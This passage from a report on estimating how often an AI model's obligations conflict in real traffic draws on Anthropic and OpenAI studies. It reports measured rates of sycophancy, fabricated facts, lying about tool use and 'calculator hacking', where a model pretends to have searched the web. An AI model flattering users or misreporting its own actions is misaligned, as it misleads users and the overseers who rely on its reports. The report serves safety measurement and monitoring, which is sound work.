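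Requests for personal guidance are much more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. In 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. That share could be different without the filter. Of these guidance conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

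The 6% is more than six times the share of advice requests that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found in WildChat. They looked only at first messages, on a different service and with a different definition of advice. Nobody has checked whether their 25% holds for Claude's users, so multiplying it by the 6% to get 1.5% does not give a reliable estimate of the share of Claude conversations that contain a value tension. They counted only 23 tensions in WildChat, and there is no reason to expect the same share in questions about careers as in questions about marriages.

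When people ask for personal guidance, frankness often conflicts with their wish for agreement. Anthropic also describes a less obvious conflict over referring users to professionals. Claude isn't designed to replace professionals, so it recommends human help on matters such as medication doses or immigration. But some users told Claude that they were using AI precisely because they couldn't find or afford a professional, so referring them to one may be cautious but useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many such conversations it found, though that number would be closer to a conflict rate than the 6%.

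### Rates that include the model's mistakes

Sycophancy is one way of handling a conflict badly. Anthropic's guidance study used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship advice accounts for about a third of the sycophantic conversations because it is fairly common and has a high rate of sycophancy.

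The 9% is the product of two of the three rates, the share of guidance conversations with a conflict and the share of those conflicts that Claude handled badly (f_c). It isn't f_c itself, because most of the guidance conversations in the denominator may have contained no conflict. If conflicts arose in 30% of the conversations, Claude handled 30% of them badly, but if they arose in 90%, it handled only 10% badly.

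The figure suggests a minimum for this type of conflict. If Claude gave up some honesty in every sycophantic conversation because the user wanted to hear something else, then honesty and the user's wishes conflicted in at least 9% of the guidance conversations, which is about 3,400 conversations or 0.5% of the 639,000. The total would also include conflicts that Claude handled well and any that arose outside personal guidance. The minimum would be lower if Claude sometimes flattered people who hadn't wanted it, or if the classifier flagged too many conversations. Anthropic manually checked only a small subset of the results.

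The study also measured how often users pushed back against Claude, which happened in 21% of relationship conversations and an average of 15% across other domains. Pushback is visible before Claude responds to it, so it is closer to a trigger for conflict than sycophancy is. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But a user who pushes back may be right, in which case Claude can change its mind without being dishonest.

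Sharma and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems. They measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will lead users to form false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or act in ways that don't fit their values (action distortion). Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk of each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe.

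Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), for distorted value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

The reality distortion rating depends on Claude's reply. If a user is convinced he has a rare disease, the conversation is rated "none" when Claude points out that many conditions share his symptoms, and "severe" when Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats. The 0.076% is therefore closer to w_c × f_c than to w_c, and it would fall if Claude got better at correcting people. The severe ratings for value judgments and actions depend mainly on how much the user hands over to Claude, so they are closer to measuring how often a situation occurs.

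For the last two, the obligations are to do what the user asks and to respect the user's own judgment. In one common pattern, people asked Claude for complete romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for more. Writing a message for someone isn't a conflict in itself, but the obligations do conflict if the user wants Claude to make all their decisions and no reply could do that while leaving the judgment to them.

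User ratings give some evidence that the obligations conflict, because pleasing users in the moment and serving their later interests seem to have required different replies. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where users appeared to have already acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, but users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

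Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

The study's screening step removed purely technical chats and chats in which the user showed malicious intent. Both groups matter for a count of conflicts, and in the malicious chats, helping the user often conflicts with preventing harm. The screening also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

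The accuracy measure for the main classifier is not very demanding either. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. The classifier found moderate reality distortion potential in about one in 245 conversations, five times as often as severe. If moderate cases mislabeled as severe were a tenth as common as the reported moderate cases, they would make up more than half of the reported severe cases.

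Failure rates in *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish about their models, can't always fill these gaps, because developers may deliberately test hard cases, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor, in its newer system cards, whether Claude's guidance is honest and preserves users' autonomy.

### The figures in one table

The table lists the rates by the traffic they come from. Two rates are directly comparable only if they come from the same traffic and have the same entry under "Share of". The last column shows whether a rate could change if the model replied differently to the same users.

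| Traffic | What researchers counted | Rate | Share of | Depends on the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Requests for personal advice | 0.9% | English first messages | No |
| WildChat | Advice requests with a tension between the user's values | 0.23% | English first messages | No |
| Claude.ai, February 2025 | Claude reframed the user's values | 6.6% | Subjective conversations | Yes |
| Claude.ai, February 2025 | Claude resisted the user's values | 5.4% | Subjective conversations | Yes |
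| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users | Slightly |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages | Slightly |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users | Slightly |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Messages | Slightly |
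| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users | Slightly |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | Messages | Slightly |
| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | Conversations | Slightly |
| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Conversations | Yes |
| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe value judgment distortion potential | About 0.05% | Conversations | Partly |
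| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe action distortion potential | About 0.02% | Conversations | Partly |
| Claude.ai, March–April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% | Conversations, filtered for unique users | No |
| Claude.ai, March–April 2026 | Sycophantic behaviour | 9% | Guidance conversations | Yes |

The count describes the user, but the model's earlier replies can affect what the user writes next. For instance, if a model encourages attachment, the user may show more of it later in the same conversation.

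### Operators against users

Nobody seems to have published a rate for conflicts between operators' and users' instructions in real traffic either. This is a serious gap, because such conflicts may be common. For example, an airline's chatbot told to discuss only flights will regularly get questions about hotels.

The existing studies were unlikely to find these conflicts. The Claude studies cover only Claude.ai, which has no outside operators. OpenAI's figures cover distress in ChatGPT conversations, and WildChat's users talked to a free chatbot. Researchers who study conflicting instructions usually create the conflicts themselves, as Kariyappa and Suh did, so their tests can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in real use.

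An operator could measure the rate for its own product without waiting for a developer, because it already has its system prompt and, if it keeps logs, its users' messages. If the airline labelled 2,000 random turns and found that in 100 of them the user had asked for something its instructions forbid, the conflict rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%.

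## How rates change with products, users and time

Suppose the airline measures its chatbot's conflict rate again six months later, this time with a tagger. The tagger flags 8% of turns as conflicts between the customer's request and the airline's instructions, up from the 5% that people found before. Customers may be asking for more things that the chatbot isn't allowed to discuss. The airline may have since banned it from discussing refunds, so that the same refund questions now count as conflicts. Or more customers may be writing in Portuguese, where the tagger makes more mistakes.

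When customers start asking about different things, the mix of situations in the traffic a team measured differs from the mix in the traffic it wants to predict. This is called *distribution shift*. New instructions change what counts as a conflict, and unfamiliar text changes how often the tagger is wrong. Any of these changes can raise the reported rate.

The airline can separate these causes if it kept the old prefixes. It first relabels those prefixes under the new instructions. If 6.5% of the old turns now count as conflicts, the refund ban explains 1.5 points of the rise. People then label a random sample of the new turns. If they find conflicts in 7%, tagger errors explain another point, and changes in what customers ask explain the remaining 0.5. The airline would need large samples, because with 2,000 turns the margin of error is about a point either way.

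Developers face the same problem when they revise a specification. In October 2025, OpenAI made its Model Spec more explicit about not affirming delusional beliefs. That change could have immediately raised a count of conflicts under the Spec, even if users' messages stayed the same.

### Reweighting by group

A team that has measured the conflict rate separately for several groups of traffic can predict the overall rate for a different mix. The groups could be products, topics, languages or kinds of user. If P(k) is the share of turns in group k, then:

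*P(c) = sum over groups k of P(k) × P(c given k)*

Suppose a conflict type comes up 20 times per 100,000 turns in a developer's chat product and 200 times per 100,000 in its agents.

| Mix of turns | Conflicts from chat | Conflicts from agents | Total per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% agents | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 60% chat, 40% agents | 12 | 80 | 92 |

The total more than doubles even though nothing has changed inside either product. A developer who saw only the totals might waste weeks looking for a cause in its newest model.

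The prediction also becomes less precise as the agents' share grows. If the agents' rate is based on only ten conflicts, its standard error is about 63 per 100,000. This contributes about 6 per 100,000 to the total rate's error at the 90/10 mix, but about 25 at 60/40. A developer that expects its agents' share to grow should therefore label more agent turns now.

### How fast the mix of uses changes

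Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The March 2026 edition reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% (Anthropic, 2026). Some students were on winter break, and a wave of new sign-ups brought in more casual users.

Changes like these may affect the overall rate less than they appear to. Suppose a conflict type occurs 30 times per 100,000 conversations in personal use, 20 in coursework and 10 at work. The overall rate would then go from 18.9 to 19.6, a change too small for most teams to detect. A new mix changes the overall rate a lot only if the groups have very different rates, as chat and agents do in the table.

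Conflicts can also move from one product to another. Handa and colleagues found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of Claude.ai queries around the start of 2025, and Anthropic found 35% in February 2026. The share must have risen in between, because it fell by 18% after August 2025. Anthropic attributes the fall to coding migrating to its API, where its coding agent, Claude Code, now accounts for much of the traffic. A team that measured only Claude.ai could conclude that coding conflicts were becoming rarer when they had only moved to the API.

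Some changes happen within days. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use makes up around 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork (an Anthropic product for longer tasks) on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A team that sampled only that week would greatly overestimate how often users ask for help with deductions they aren't entitled to.

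ChatGPT's users are changing too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users on individual plans. This could affect both the conflicts that arise and the tagger's accuracy. OpenAI's first-quarter update (2026) lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the fastest-growing workplace tasks.

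Outside researchers can get some of the P(k) values they need from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's total traffic comes from agents.

Agent use is growing, though. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Few other companies are likely to be close to that ratio. These figures don't measure the share of turns that come from agents, which a developer would have to get from its own logs.

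### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the rate inside each group stays the same. A similar assumption failed in a comparison in Anthropic's June report, where a classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork.

About a third of that gap arises because people make different things with the two kinds of product, and the rest because they delegate more to Claude Code when making the same thing. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Reweighting the chat figures to match Claude Code's mix of outputs would therefore predict only about a third of the gap. The scale measures autonomy, not conflicts, but a model that acts with more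 autonomy probably also runs into different conflicts.

Events outside the product can also change the conflict rate within a group. In the earlier example, users asked the model to get a fee waived in 0.2% of turns, and the obligations conflicted in 15% of those. If airlines tighten their policies and the 15% becomes 30%, the conflict rate doubles. Reweighting by topic would miss this change, because people ask for waivers as often as before.

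### Label shift

In the airline case, the conflicts look the same as before, but there are more of them. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) studies this kind of change. In its example, a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a cough is much more likely to mean pneumonia in January.

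Let x be the prefix and y its label. The *label-shift assumption* is that p(y) may change but p(x given y) does not. Reweighting instead assumes *covariate shift*, where p(x) may change but p(y given x) does not.

Under label shift, the tagger's error rates carry over from the old traffic to the new. The team measures them once on labelled data, runs the same tagger on new unlabelled turns, and writes one equation for each label i:

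*share flagged as i = sum over labels j of (share of true j flagged as i) × (true share of j)*

It then solves for the true shares, q = C⁻¹q̃, where C is the matrix of error rates and q̃ is the vector of flagged shares. With two labels, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. With more labels, it also corrects for the tagger mislabeling one conflict type as another.

Suppose a tagger labels 80% of type 1 conflicts correctly, mistakes 10% of them for type 2 and misses 10%. It does equally well on type 2, and it flags 0.1% of harmless turns as each type. Next month it flags 0.309% of turns as type 1 and 0.519% as type 2. If t₁ and t₂ are the true shares:

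*0.309% = 0.8 × t₁ + 0.1 × t₂ + 0.001 × (1 − t₁ − t₂)*

*0.519% = 0.1 × t₁ + 0.8 × t₂ + 0.001 × (1 − t₁ − t₂)*

The corrected shares are about 0.2% for type 1 and 0.5% for type 2, so the uncorrected share for type 1 was more than 50% too high.

The method also requires every type in the new traffic to have appeared in the old labelled data, so it can't detect a new kind of conflict. The tagger must respond differently to each type, or the equations have no unique solution. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which applies the estimator repeatedly as new data arrive, notes that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes alternatives, including one that penalizes estimates far from the old mix.

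Lipton and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, the true mix has changed if and only if the mix of the classifier's outputs has changed. A team can therefore test for shift by comparing the tagger's flags from two different months, without new human labels.

Label shift is a risky assumption when a developer launches a new product, because the harmless turns change too. An agent's transcripts are full of code, error messages and other people's emails. If these raise the tagger's false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, they would add about 100 false flags per 100,000 turns, far more than the 20 real cases of a conflict that occurs at that rate. The method is safer for the same product a few weeks later, but people should still check a sample of the new turns.

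### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tested how well old conversations predict a new model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick random turns from an existing model's traffic, give the unreleased model the conversation up to each one, and have it write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders count the known kinds in real traffic to check the forecast.

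The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series Thinking models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about businesses that build their own products.

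Eleven of the 20 tracked categories concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The main comparison used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These exist for only nine of the content categories. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate in one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

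That gap partly reflects how Williams and colleagues scored ties. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties, in which it had found no failures involving extremism in either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score would be 9 out of 10 against 7 for Challenging Prompts. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the score was 20 against 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies:

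| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, while an estimate that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would have been about three times too low.

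Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern can't show where to use the simulation before a release, because nobody knows then which categories will change.

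Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its results. They later corrected and disclosed a mistyped rate that had favoured the simulation. The simulation was also more accurate than the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but they treat this result as unconfirmed because of another late correction.

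OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error, a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. That rules out type C, which comes up once in a million turns.

### What this means for conflict rates

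Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour rather than conflict, so their results don't show how well anyone can predict w_c. A model can invent a fact when none of its obligations conflict, and it can handle thousands of conflicts without misbehaving. However, Williams and colleagues also split their errors into two parts, one of which is relevant.

To do this, they had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own traffic as well as to the older ones from GPT-5.2:

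- *Environment error* is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates on its own traffic. The model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so the difference comes from the simulation, for instance from tools that behave unrealistically.
- *Prefix error* is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the old and new prefixes. The simulation is the same, so the difference comes from what the conversations contain.

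Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For chat, the prefix part is most directly relevant to conflict rates, because a conflict tagger works from the prefix without a simulated reply. A developer could run the same tagger on prefixes from before and after a release and compare the rates.

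Conflict rates could change by more than a factor of 2.5. That figure is encouraging, but it covers only 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release of a similar model, with about six weeks between the two sets of prefixes. Even a 2.5-fold change could raise a conflict's frequency from 20 to 50 per 100,000 turns. Prefix error could also hide a change if conflicts became more common but easier to handle. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a step change in what models can do.

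The rate for a typical category varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Updates to the system prompt during the deployment may explain some of this, but it still seems best to use the most recent prefixes available.

When the simulation was repeated with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023–2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat simulation identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. An outside researcher might use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but these figures don't show that its estimates of conflict rates would be equally accurate.

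### Why agents are harder to predict

In an agent run, unlike a chat where the user writes the next message, much of what the model reads next depends on what it has just done. In the airline case, an old agent might email customer service and learn that only bereaved travellers get a refund. A new agent might read the fee rules on the website first and never reach the point where lying could get a refund. If a team replays the old transcript up to that email, the new agent faces a conflict it wouldn't have reached by itself.

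Letting an unreleased agent contact real airlines would avoid the problem but could do damage. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. They gave the simulating model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated runs. It picked the simulated run as real in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model lacked these resources and in 49.5% when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

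This is impressive for coding, but a run can look realistic and still give the wrong conflict rate. In the airline case, the obligations conflict only if the airline's refund policy is strict. The imitator could generate a strict policy or a generous one, and either email would look real. For such conflicts, a team should take the policies from recorded runs or from a sample of actual airlines.

Even counting past conflicts is difficult. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent session, so it sampled individual tool calls. Nearly half of these were for software engineering. A session with 300 calls is 300 times as likely to appear in such a sample as a session with one, so the sample over-represents long sessions.

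Longer runs can also raise the rate per turn. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. With the one-in-a-thousand chance per action used earlier, doubling a run from 300 to 600 actions raises the chance of at least one conflict from 26% to 45%. Also counting conflicts per action would show that individual actions had not become riskier.

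### Products without a history

A developer launching a new product has no traffic to sample, but it can use rates from similar products as a starting range. If a conflict occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns in chat and 200 times per 100,000 turns in an existing agent, the rate for a new travel agent might fall between the two, though it could also fall outside that range.

Next, the developer can release the product to a small, random share of its users and count the conflicts. Suppose people label 5,000 turns and find four conflicts. The estimate is 80 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 205, so the sample has barely narrowed the original range. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 60 per 100,000. They would need to label 15,000 turns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a conflict that occurs 20 times per 100,000.

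Some formulas break down if the count is zero. Williams and colleagues use a simple adjustment, where K is the number of cases and N the number of turns:

*adjusted rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)*

If no conflicts appear in 5,000 turns, this gives a rate of 10 per 100,000. That figure is convenient for comparing rates as ratios, but the developer should still publish the upper bound of 60 per 100,000.

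Test users should be chosen at random, because volunteers and early adopters differ from the people who come later. On Claude.ai, 38% of conversations with people who signed up a year earlier are about personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The user base can also change quickly after launch. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a rate measured in early January would have covered only about half of the later users.

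Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates from day 7 to day 21 after release. A similar window would suit a first estimate of how often obligations conflict, since many people probably spend the first few days trying out the system. The developer should still look for severe conflicts from the first day.

### Users who adapt

A model's replies also change what users ask next. Suppose that 200 users in a million turns each ask for something that conflicts with another obligation. There are 200 conflicts if the model agrees, but 400 if a new model refuses and half of these users rephrase the request twice. The conflict rate per turn has doubled, although the same people want the same thing. Some of them may stop asking over the following months, which would lower the rate again.

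Counting users or conversations with at least one conflict avoids most of the first effect. A simulation based on the prefixes of old conversations does not capture this effect at all, because the users in those conversations were responding to the old model.

It isn't clear how much people change their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users changed very little over six months, while OpenAI reports that after six months people send 50% more ChatGPT messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. But the number of kinds of task someone has ever tried can't go down, so it would rise even if people tried each new kind once and then went back to their old habits.

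Agent users seem to change their habits with experience. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are still watching. Part of the difference may be because people who dislike the tool stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. If more users leave their agents alone, fewer will be there to answer questions, and some cases that a clarifying question could have resolved will become real conflicts.

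Attackers deliberately adapt, and a few of them can produce much of the data. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payments by AI agents, a single session produced 47.9% of the outcomes at three of the attack levels. A team should report attacks separately from ordinary use and state how many accounts made them.

### When to measure again

Anthropic used to base each Economic Index report on a seven-day sample and now samples some conversations every day. Taking a small sample every day also makes sense for estimating conflict rates, because it covers weekends and deadlines, and the team can combine the days into a monthly rate. To allow for school terms and tax seasons, the team should compare each month with the same month a year earlier as well as with the month before.

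The team should take an extra measurement as soon as there is a new model, a new tool, a large new group of users, or a change to the specification. If the specification changes, the team should label the same turns under both versions so that it can continue the old series alongside the new one for a while.

The team should also keep a fixed set of old prefixes with human labels and run the tagger on it every month. Because the text is fixed, any change in the answers must come from the tagger. This check won't reveal mistakes on new kinds of text, so people also need to label some recent turns.

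Whether a change is real depends on how much the rate normally varies. Suppose a team labels 500,000 turns a month and finds 100 conflicts in May and 130 in June, so the rate goes from 20 to 26 per 100,000. Sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of about 3.0, which makes the rise just significant at the usual 5% level. But suppose earlier data show that the true rate also varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000. If the weeks vary independently, averaging over four weeks reduces this to 1.5 for each month. The full standard error is then:

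*√(3.0² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 3.7*

The rise of 6 is now only 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be ordinary variation.

A team that tracks 50 types every month makes about 600 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, about 30 of them would look significant even if nothing had changed. A stricter rule is to call a change real only if it passes a statistical test and people confirm it on a sample of recent turns. To pass the test, the change must exceed three standard errors, or exceed two in the same direction in two separate months. The limit of three standard errors alone would give one or two false alarms a year. Once a change is confirmed, the team can use the reweighting formula to see whether it came from the mix of products or from inside one of them.

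If the team flags only changes of at least three standard errors, it needs about 450,000 labelled turns in each month to catch a rise from 20 to 30 per 100,000 about half the time, and more if rates vary from week to week. Stratified sampling reduces that number. Type C cases are too rare for such a rule. One case after a year with none doesn't prove that the rate has risen, but someone should read the conversation the same day.
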